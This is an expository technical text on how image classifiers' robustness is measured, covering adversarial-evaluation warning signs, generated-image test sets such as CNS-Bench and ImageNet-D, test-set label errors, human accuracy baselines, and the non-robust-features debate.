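*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a widely used checklist by Carlini and colleagues: use adaptive attacks, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each has run long enough to converge. A reader who has only the published figures can look for these warning signs:

- **Accuracy stays above zero with an enormous budget.** If the adversary may change every value by 0.5, she can turn any image into the same uniform grey. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore expects an accuracy of 0% from any network that isn't masking its gradients. A higher figure means that the attack is failing.
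- **A stronger attack lowers accuracy a lot.** For one defence that Zimmermann and colleagues studied, the original PGD attack left 32.32%, a version with automatic step sizes left 8.16%, and FAB left 0.71%. If more steps or more starting points still reduce the score, the search has not converged.
- **An attack without gradients beats one with gradients.** An adversary who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the gradients are probably misleading.
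- **The only attack is FGSM.** A network with catastrophic overfitting would pass.
- **The defence contains rounding, randomness or an optimisation step**, and its developers used only standard attacks.
- **The result is an average over attacks.** If one attack breaks 30% of the images and another breaks a different 30%, the average accuracy is 70%, but an adversary who can use both leaves only 40%.
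- **The test used few images.** Attacks are slow, so many papers use only part of the test set. With about 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is three points either way, more than the improvement that many new defences report. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set and a shortened AutoAttack, and its figures came out about half a point above the leaderboard's.

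## Testing on generated images

An adversarial perturbation has to be small, but an image generator can make much larger changes. A tester can use it to create new pictures, such as a horse in deep snow or a leather backpack. Test results can depend heavily on the generator. One CIFAR-10 classifier scored 87%, 69% and 39% on images from three generators.

### Why and how testers generate images

With a generator, a tester can make as many images of a class as she wants. She can change one factor at a time, such as the background, whereas two real photographs of horses usually differ in many ways. She can also produce conditions that are rare in photo collections. For example, OOD-CV, a set of real photographs for testing robustness, has 500 taken in bad weather, but when Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) sorted these by type in *CNS-Bench*, they found only 24 of fog. An accuracy measured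 on 24 images has a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

Testers use several kinds of generator:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and rebuilds the image from it. Changing the vector slightly gives a variation of the image.
- A class-conditional GAN (generative adversarial network) turns a class label and a random latent vector into an image. Its developer trains it against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones.
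- A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion do this under the guidance of a written prompt.
- An editing program changes a real photograph, for example by following a written instruction.
- A renderer gives precise control over angle and light, but Dünkel and colleagues point out that someone has to supply three-dimensional models for every class, and that snow is very hard to render.

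With any of these, the test goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a class and the one factor to vary, and write the prompt or set the condition.
2. Generate many images, with and without the change.
3. Filter out images that do not show the intended class, usually with another model.
4. Have people label a random sample of the rest.
5. Run the classifier and compare its accuracy on the changed images with its accuracy on the unchanged generated ones.

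In step 4, people should choose a label themselves rather than confirm the intended one. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, a 2022 study by Riccio and Tonella, two people labelled each generated image as one of the ten digits or "Not a handwritten digit". This catches both meaningless scribbles and clear pictures of the wrong digit.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 classifier on 100 images from each of three generators. They trained the generators on the same images as the classifiers, but the diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, had already been pretrained on other images.

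| | MNIST classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy they list for real images | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| VAE images | 99% | 39% |
| GAN images | 99% | 69% |
| Diffusion images | 87% | 87% |

The classifier is the same within each column, so the differences come from the generators. This is clearest for the VAE, which only compressed and rebuilt real test images, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about half. On MNIST, the diffusion model did worst, perhaps because it had first learned from colour pictures. It is also slow, taking 1.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 1.7 milliseconds for the GAN, so a test set of 10,000 images would take over five hours to generate rather than 17 seconds.

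### Errors that belong to the generator

Suppose a share $q$ of the generated images show the intended class, and the classifier is right on a share $a$ of those. On the other images it outputs the intended label, wrongly, with probability $m$. Measured accuracy is then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)\,m$$

If $q$ is 95%, $a$ is 94% and $m$ is zero, measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.3%. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 94% would appear to have lost 4.7 points even though it was not brittle.

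A tester can correct for this if she knows $q$, but having people check a small sample of images gives only a rough estimate of it. If they find the intended class in 285 of 300 images, the margin of error on $q$ is 2.5 points. A measured accuracy of 89.3% is then compatible with a true $a$ between 91.6% and 96.5%. With 3,000 images, the range narrows to between 93.2% and 94.8%.

Generators can miss the intended class much more often than this. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, steered a diffusion model trained without labels towards each CIFAR-10 class. A separate classifier assigned 77.1% of the images to the intended class with one existing method, 86.0% with another and 96.6% with their own. If someone used these images as test sets, these percentages would be the classifier's accuracy, which would differ by nearly 20 points between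 the first set and the last with no change to its weights.

Even when a generated image shows the right class, it may contain artefacts, such as blur or odd textures, that affect a classifier's prediction but not a person's. A simple check is to pass real test images through the generator without asking for any change, then measure the classifier's accuracy on the output. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) call this latent reconstruction accuracy in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*. If it is well below the accuracy on the original images, the generator is damaging them. This check works only for generators that can encode a real image. With other generators, a tester can measure the drop in accuracy from unchanged generated images instead of from real ones.

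Lack of variety is harder to notice, because every image may look fine. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which they produce only a few kinds of image for each class. If 10,000 generated images amount to only 500 distinct ones, the margin of error on an accuracy of 90% is 2.6 percentage points rather than 0.6. Text-to-image models have a setting called the guidance scale. Maryam and colleagues explain that a high value keeps images close to the prompt but may reduce their diversity. Raising it to reduce label errors can therefore limit the test set to the most typical examples of a class, such as horses.

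### Snow and cartoon style by degrees

Adding "in heavy snow" to a prompt is all or nothing, and it often changes the whole picture. CNS-Bench instead adds the snow gradually. For each class and each kind of change, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and added it to the diffusion model's weights $\theta$ in an adjustable amount $s$:

$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

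At $s = 0$ the model generates the ordinary picture. They raised $s$ to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, starting from the same random noise each time. They left the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout forms, so that the images show much the same dog in deeper and deeper snow. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, eight of style (such as cartoon, graffiti and plush toy) and six of weather. This required 1,400 adapters, which took about 2,000 hours of GPU time to train.

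Stronger changes destroy the object more often. Annotators checked snow and cartoon images made from pictures that had been fine before the change. About 2% no longer clearly showed the class at strength $s = 1$, rising to 8% at 1.5, 16% at 2 and 29% at 2.5. Without a filter, these generator errors would be mistaken for a gradual drop in the classifier's accuracy.

The filter combines four similarity checks. Two use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare the image with a written description. The other two use CLIP and DINOv2 to compare it with the unchanged image. The filter discards an image that fails at least two checks. On the hand-labelled images, it removed 88% of the wrong-class images and 12% of the good ones. It reduced the benchmark from 420,000 images to 192,168. In a final check of 300 images, people judged three (1%) to be of the wrong class, although the sample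 is so small that the true share could be nearly 3%.

The table gives results for five classifiers of similar size, all trained on ImageNet alone. The last column is the relative corruption error from ImageNet-C, where AlexNet scores 1 and lower is better.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy, strongest change | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba (state-space model) | 91% | 80% | 0.574 |
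| DeiT3 (transformer, modern training) | 91% | 79% | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt (modern convolutional network) | 93% | 79% | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 (older convolutional network) | 89% | 73% | 0.790 |
| ViT (transformer, earlier training) | 87% | 69% | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks, but that is a lot to infer from one network that leads DeiT3 by one point at the strongest change. The gap between ViT and DeiT3, both transformers, is much larger, so training methods seem to matter more than the type of network.

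Pretraining the same ViT design on a larger labelled collection also lowered its error, from 0.926 to 0.722. Pretraining on ImageNet images without their labels lowered it to 0.636, 0.669 or 0.732, depending on the method. The researchers take this as evidence that learning without labels helps more than extra labelled data, but the third method helped slightly less. Their appendix also gives 0.676 instead of 0.636 for the first method.

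Increasing the change gradually reveals patterns that a single average would hide. On painting-style images, ViT loses the least accuracy when the change is slight but more than the other models when it is strong. With cartoon style, most failures appear suddenly at $s = 1.5$, possibly because ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which is an understandable answer for a cartoon of a lion. The low settings are weak tests of robustness, because people could clearly see the change in only 24% of images at $s = 1$.

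The images also seem easier than real ones. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 score 71.5% and 80.2% on ImageNet's validation photographs, but 90% and 91% on the unchanged generated images. Part of the increase comes from the choice of 100 classes, which the researchers found raised the starting accuracy. But the gap between the two networks also shrinks from nearly nine points to one, so accuracy on the generated images is a poor way to distinguish them.

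A comparison with real weather supports the same conclusion. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV correctly classified about 95% of generated weather images for $s$ up to 1.5, but only 70.3% of real snow photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other problems in the real photographs, such as low quality and partly hidden objects. They may be right, but a developer who relied on the generated snow would still have greatly overestimated the classifier's accuracy in real snow.

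### Filtering with another model

A filter can make a test easier by removing the images that a classifier would get wrong. In the extreme case, a tester who filtered the images with the classifier being tested would always measure 100% accuracy.

When the filter is a different model from the classifier being tested, its effect on measured accuracy depends on how many errors the two models share. Suppose 100 generated images all show the right class, and each model gets 20 wrong. The filter removes the 20 images it misclassifies. If the models' errors are unrelated, the classifier would have missed four of those, so it gets 64 of the remaining 80 right, and its accuracy is still 80%. If the models share 15 errors, the classifier gets 75 of the remaining 80 right, or 94%, which hides most of its brittleness.

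In CNS-Bench, a filter based only on CLIP's comparison with text removed 36% of the good images, three times as many as the combined filter. The removed images tended to be the hard ones, so ResNet-50's accuracy drop looked smaller than it did on the hand-filtered images. To limit the overlap with the tested classifiers, which were trained on ImageNet, the researchers used no filter trained on it.

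*ImageNet-D* filters in the opposite direction. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate objects from 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". One version of CLIP classified about 94% to 96% of these images correctly, compared with 75% on ImageNet, which would have been a reassuring result for robustness to odd backgrounds. They then kept only the images that four models, including three versions of CLIP, all got wrong, and had people check these.

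Selecting images that the models fail on also raises the share with wrong labels. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 generated images show the wrong object, and all four models reject the intended label for each of them. If the models also share 200 genuine errors, a third of the selected images have wrong labels, compared with 1% of the original 10,000. Human checking is therefore essential. For ImageNet-D, graduate students checked the images first, followed by 679 online workers, and 4,835 images remained.

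A 101-layer ResNet scores 12.6% on this final set and 67.7% on ImageNet. But the researchers also selected shared failures from ImageNet's photographs in the same way, and tested three models on both sets.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs selected as failures | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, a version not used for selection | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
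| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

All three models do worse on the selected real photographs, so selection alone can account for scores as low as those on ImageNet-D. The set is useful for studying mistakes that many models share. It does not estimate how often a classifier would misidentify a backpack in a wheat field. (LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two chat models from 2023, had to choose between the right label and one tempting wrong label. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA did no better than chance.)

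### Altering images against the tested classifier

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, combine an adversarial search with a label check by other models. They start from a real test image and proceed as follows:

1. A generator called VQGAN redraws the image with a small change that raises the tested classifier's loss.
2. Three pretrained models vote on what the new image shows. Two of them, CLIP and CoCa, match images with text, and the third is a robust network from RobustBench.
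3. If the majority still gives the original label, the search continues from the new image, for up to 50 rounds.
4. If not, the search returns to the last image that passed and stops.

They report the accuracy on the altered images, and also divide it by clean accuracy.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.1% | 24.8% | 25% |
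| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 49.3% | 52% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3% | 30.6% | 40% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 45.4% | 55% |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | 81.7% | 54.9% | 67% |

ConvNeXt and Swin differ in accuracy by nearly ten points on altered images, although they are almost equally accurate on clean ones. Training methods that improve accuracy on ImageNet-C also don't always improve it on this test. Training on images with altered painting styles raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 45.2% but left its accuracy on the test's altered images at 30.6%. Zhang, Pan and colleagues similarly found that four training methods that improve ImageNet-C scores did not improve scores on ImageNet-D.

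The choice of generator matters much less here than in the CIFAR-10 comparison. With five generators, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed between 30.3% and 32.4%. It probably varied so little because the method starts from real images and checks each small step.

The method's weak point is the vote, which can be wrong in two ways. If a 7 has turned into a 1 but the models still classify it as a 7, the tested classifier is marked wrong for correctly answering 1. If a person could still read the digit but the models can't recognise it, the search stops early and may miss real errors. A classifier that makes the same mistakes as the voting models therefore has an advantage. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP is imperfect on most of these datasets, which is why they use three models. They also acknowledge that such models may do poorly in specialised fields such as medical imaging.

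They also give a mathematical argument for relying on large pretrained models. Each dataset has a collection bias, which they treat as a random error with an average of zero. A model trained on many datasets averages these errors, so with ten datasets of equal size the variance falls to a tenth. But they assume the biases are independent. If photographers everywhere tend to centre their subjects, ten collections of photographs will share that bias and averaging will not remove it.

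Comparing classifiers is also difficult because each one is tested on images altered specifically against it. The researchers themselves say that accuracies on different sets can't show which classifier is more robust, because one set may be harder. Dividing each accuracy by the classifier's clean accuracy does not correct for this difference in difficulty.

### Searching a generator's latent space

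A tester can change the latent vector from which a generator produces an image, rather than the image's pixels. Small changes to the vector can alter an object's pose, colour or style, so the tester can find images that the usual limits on pixel changes would exclude.

Maryam and colleagues did this with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities. For each generated image that the classifier got right, they made 25 random variations of its latent vector. They scored each by the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability of any other class, so that a negative score meant a misclassification. They kept the ten with the lowest scores, combined and varied these to make new ones, and repeated this up to 250 times. If the best score stopped improving, they made the changes larger. Two people then judged each misclassified image. These are the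 counts for the larger of two starting step sizes:

| Dataset and generator | Starting images | Misclassified variation found | Judged valid | Also still the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VAE | 99 | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST, GAN | 99 | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST, diffusion | 87 | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, VAE | 39 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, GAN | 69 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion | 87 | 87 | 54 | 37 |

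Without the human check, a tester would have reported that the CIFAR-10 classifier failed on every starting image. People confirmed 37 of 87 failures (43%) with the best generator, but only five of 69 with the GAN. Many of the other images showed no recognizable object, or showed another class that the classifier may have named correctly. The search favors images that lower the classifier's confidence in the expected class, and often the easiest way to produce one is to change what the image shows.

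An adversary who can calculate gradients can search more efficiently. If the generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$ into an image, the loss $\ell(G(z), y)$ has a gradient with respect to $z$, and PGD can follow it just as it does with pixels. Buzhinsky and colleagues use this method and take care to keep the altered vectors plausible, because a generator typically learns from vectors whose entries are random with a variance of one. Adding independent noise with a variance of one doubles the variance, and the generator may produce a meaningless image from such a vector. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{2}$ brings the variance back to one.

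They compared five classifiers on each of three image collections. Classifiers with higher clean accuracy tended to resist latent changes better, but those more resistant to ordinary adversarial perturbations did not. For adversarially robust classifiers, however, the smallest harmful latent change altered the image more visibly. Five classifiers per collection is a small sample for conclusions about correlation. The size of a latent change is also meaningful only for a particular generator, so budgets cannot be compared across studies.

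### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

Researchers also use classifiers to judge generators. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) defines GAN-test as the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. This is the same calculation as testing a classifier's robustness on generated images, except that a low score counts against the generator. Either a brittle classifier or a bad generator can produce a low score, so someone has to look at the images to tell which is responsible.

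GAN-train reverses GAN-test by training the classifier on generated images and testing it on real ones. A generator that drew the same perfect horse over and over could have an excellent GAN-test score, but a classifier trained on its images would fail on most real horses. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) uses the same test as GAN-train. When the classifier was trained on images from BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN, its top-1 accuracy was 27.9% lower than when it was trained on the original data. The test also identified classes that generators had failed to capture, but neither GAN-train nor this version of it measures the robustness of an existing classifier.

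Training a classifier on generated images can help a tester decide whether to trust the generator. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of their generated images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by two percentage points. The gain on ImageNet-R means the generated styles must have something in common with real ones.

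Training on generated images can also inflate a classifier's score on a generated test set. Robust classifiers trained on diffusion images, as in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), may do well partly because the test images' style is familiar from training. Zhang, Pan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on generated images that their selection models had classified correctly, and a second copy on more ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-D, which consists of generated images, the first scored 27.9% and the second 10.4%. The gap was much smaller on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with varied backgrounds, where they scored 26.1% and 24.8%.

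## Finding out why accuracy fell

A drop in accuracy on a harder test set can have three causes. The labels may be wrong, as when a generator draws a donkey instead of a horse. The images may be harder for everyone, people included. Or the classifier may rely on features that the change removes or distorts. Only this last cause is brittleness, so a tester should rule out the other two before blaming the classifier:

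1. Have people relabel a random sample from both test sets, then correct or discard the labels they reject.
2. Compare people's accuracy on the two sets, using the corrected labels. If theirs falls too, the new images are harder.
3. On images that people still find easy, change one suspected feature at a time, such as the background, and see whether the classifier's answers change.

In an invented example, a classifier makes 60 errors on 1,000 original images and 200 on 1,000 new ones, so its accuracy drops by 14 points. People then find that the label is wrong or impossible to decide for 10 of the original images and 80 of the new ones. Of these, 5 original images and 70 new ones had been counted as errors. Without these 90 images, the error rate is 5.6% (55/990) on the original set and 14.1% (130/920) on the new one, which reduces the drop to 8.6 points.

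### Wrong labels in the standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten popular test sets. They used a classifier's predicted probabilities to flag images with doubtful labels, then showed each flagged image to five online workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

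| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the set | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged as doubtful | 100 | 275 | 5,440 |
| Confirmed label errors | 15 (0.15%) | 54 (0.54%) | 2,916 (5.83%) |
| Errors where most workers agreed on one better label | 10 | 18 | 1,428 |

These rates are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts reviewed a random sample of ImageNet images that the classifier had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put ImageNet's true rate closer to 20%. But by the experts' breakdown, about half of those images show two valid classes, and only about 5% of all ImageNet images clearly belong to a single class other than their label.

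Label errors can account for at most $e + e'$ of a drop in accuracy, where $e$ and $e'$ are the shares of wrong labels in the old and new test sets. A classifier can gain at most $e$ on the old set by repeating its label errors, and lose at most $e'$ on the new set by answering correctly where the label is wrong. If the labels in CIFAR-10.1 are as accurate as those in CIFAR-10, label errors explain at most about one of the eight points that ordinary networks lost.

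Some classifiers seem to repeat label errors. On the 1,428 ImageNet images with a clear correction, a large network called NASNet ranked first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal may come from the method, because a ResNet-50 had flagged the images and proposed the corrections, so other ResNets were likely to give the corrected labels. Removing the errors from the full test set left the ranking of the 34 networks essentially unchanged.

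Label errors account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes of very accurate classifiers, which make few real ones. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a 2022 review of the apparent mistakes that top models still made on ImageNet, found that nearly half were not mistakes. Another 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

### A possible 90% ceiling on CIFAR-10

An adversarial perturbation can change what an image shows, so that its original label is no longer correct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, argue that this happens to nearly a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They base this on a forecast of the highest accuracy that adversarial training can reach on perturbed images and on a small study of human participants.

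For the forecast, they adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the number of weights $N$ and the number of training images $D$. For generated images of perfect quality, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

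The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but the 0.48 remains. A second fitted formula, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, converts the loss $L$ to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

With 316 million weights and 100 million perfect images, the loss is 0.68 and the predicted accuracy is 74%. Using a hundred times as many of each takes 10,000 times as much computation and raises the predicted accuracy to 85%. Even with unlimited weights and images, accuracy would level off at 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching the accuracy they measured for people, about 90%, would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024.

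The scaling law indicated that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Using the law, the team trained the network that MeanSparse later modified, which reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time.

The 90% figure is much less certain, because it extends the curve 16 points beyond the best network they trained. A more complicated formula they fitted leaves a loss of 0.52, which converts to a ceiling of 87%. With images as good as those from one of the generators they used, the simpler formula leaves a loss of 0.56, which converts to 84%. All the networks were WideResNets, so a different design or training method could have a different limit.

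### What three people can show

For the human study, Bartoldson and colleagues used the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled each one and rated their confidence as high or low, then labelled the clean version. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, also labelled the perturbed images.

The three people correctly labelled an average of 64% of the perturbed images they were shown. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%.

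The researchers counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers agreed on a different label, so the network was arguably right. The rest showed nothing recognisable. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

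Three people are enough to establish that such images exist, since anyone can look at the pictures and check. They are too few to fix the rate. All three worked in the same group and knew what the study was about, and nobody can tell from them how much a wider group would vary. The estimate also depends on several choices:

- The people never saw the 7,371 images that the network got right. If they would have missed 3% of these, their overall accuracy would be 88%, not 90%.
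- They did not get all of the clean images right either. Their accuracy was 25% lower on perturbed images than on clean ones. If that means percentage points, they missed about 11% of the clean versions, and the perturbations themselves account for only about 650 errors, or 6.6% of the test set.
- The validity rule lets some ambiguous images through. If an image looks equally like a cat and a dog and all four labellers guess between the two, at least two of them will pick the original label 69% of the time.
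- AutoAttack made the images to fool this particular network. An attack on another network would change the pictures differently, and perhaps make fewer or more of them unreadable.

The match between the forecast and the human score, both near 90%, is therefore partly luck. The main result about brittleness, that most of the network's failures under attack were real errors, does not depend on this match. By the team's own rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 errors were on images whose original label was still recognisable.

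### Images that change class while the answer stays the same

The usual robustness test scores a classifier's answer for a perturbed image against the original label, so the classifier gets credit for not changing a correct answer. That credit is undeserved if the perturbation has turned a 3 into a 5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such MNIST images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

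Their program took a test digit and searched the training set for the digit of another class that was closest to it after a small rotation or shift. It then made the test digit as similar to that one as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and an alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new class.

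With the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the program changed the class of 21 of 100 randomly chosen digits. With a budget of 0.4 it changed 37, and the hand-made alterations succeeded 88% of the time.

A classifier that agreed with people on all of those images would change its answer for the 21 digits, and the standard test would count each change as a failure. Its robust accuracy at 0.3 could therefore be at most about 79%, give or take eight points for sampling error. Certified accuracy on MNIST is above 90% at the same perturbation size, so some of the certified answers must be wrong.

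Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this with a network that had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On 100 digits altered by the program, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees an unchanged answer even when the right answer has changed.

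Adversarial training seems to make this fault worse. With perturbations of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose class had changed, while the best-known adversarially trained network agreed on none. This comparison uses only about 20 digits, but networks trained against larger perturbations also did steadily worse.

Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which perturbations of up to 25/255 and 32/255 changed what people saw in CIFAR-10 images. These limits are three to four times the usual 8/255, which is hard to reconcile with 7% of images becoming invalid at 8/255 unless many of those images were already borderline. Bartoldson's three labellers made errors on clean images, which suggests that some of the images were borderline before they were perturbed.

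A tester can check the perturbation budget by having people label a sample of the perturbed images, including those on which the classifier's answer did not change. If people give some of these images a different label from the original, the tester should reduce the budget or leave those images out.

### How people do on the same images

Even when every label is right, a new test set may contain more small, blurred or unusual objects than the original. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested whether this explains the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet.

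Learning to tell 1,000 classes apart takes a person months, so the researchers served as the test subjects. Five of them trained on ImageNet images, using kennel-club information to tell dog breeds apart and a 400-page guide they wrote themselves. They then labelled 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together. An answer counted as right if it named any valid class in the image, because nearly a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one.

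| | Original | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes (also trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

Person D and FixRes were almost equally accurate on the original images, but on the new images Person D's accuracy fell by 0.9 points and FixRes's by 5.9. With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error on a person's drop is nearly two points, so the new images may be slightly harder for people, but they are not five to eight points harder.

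Persons A, B and C had seen the test images while reviewing the labels, but then avoided them for six months. D and E had never seen the images, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. However, all five were highly trained, and nobody knows how much an ordinary person's accuracy would fall.

This result can be reconciled with the finding that selection bias left ImageNetV2 with more doubtful images. Selection frequency depends on what online workers noticed at a glance, while the five researchers studied each image carefully. A picture that a hurried worker passes over may still have a clear label to someone who looks carefully. Errors on such pictures count as brittleness, even if a fairer selection would have included fewer of them.

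The people made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored over 99% on both test sets, compared with 95% and 89% for the best network. Shankar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy on objects and animals separately. Misclassifying a teapot is better evidence that a network is brittle than confusing two breeds of terrier.

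Corrupted images need the same comparison, since the strongest corruptions, such as those in LAION-C, defeat people too.

### Features that people do not notice

Once a tester has ruled out bad labels and hard images, the remaining explanation is that the classifier was using something that the change removed or altered. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations often work by altering real patterns in the data that are too faint for people to see.

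They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose a faint pixel pattern averages +0.1 in photographs of horses and −0.1 in photographs of deer. The pattern helps a classifier on clean images, but a perturbation that can shift it by 0.3 can lower its average in horse photographs to −0.2, which indicates "deer". A feature based on antlers might have a size of 1, so it would still indicate the correct class after a shift of 0.3. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both features.

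To find out whether such faint patterns exist in CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take a training image, say of a horse, and choose another class, say "ship".
3. Perturb the image slightly, until the classifier answers "ship". A person still sees a horse.
4. Label the perturbed image "ship".
5. Do this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

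| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, each towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, each class towards one fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet has nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird".)

In the training set for the last row, every horse has the label "ship", so a classifier that learned from the visible animal would call real horses ships and get almost every test image wrong. The trained classifier got 43.7% of ordinary test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of ships.

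In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt each training image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good robust accuracy. The network and training method were unchanged, so the new data had made the classifier less brittle.

### What the critics found

Several researchers repeated or extended the experiment. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations also carry weak traces of visible features. These traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random classes. The version with fixed wrong classes avoids this problem because relying on visible features there leads to the wrong answer.

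Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network while ten others of the same design still classify the image correctly. Ordinary PGD perturbations at 8/255 fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for his. He then repeated the mislabelled-training experiment with both kinds. Training on PGD perturbations gave 23.7% accuracy on ordinary test images, but training on his gave only 2.5%. Some adversarial perturbations therefore exploit a quirk of a single network and contain no pattern that another can learn.

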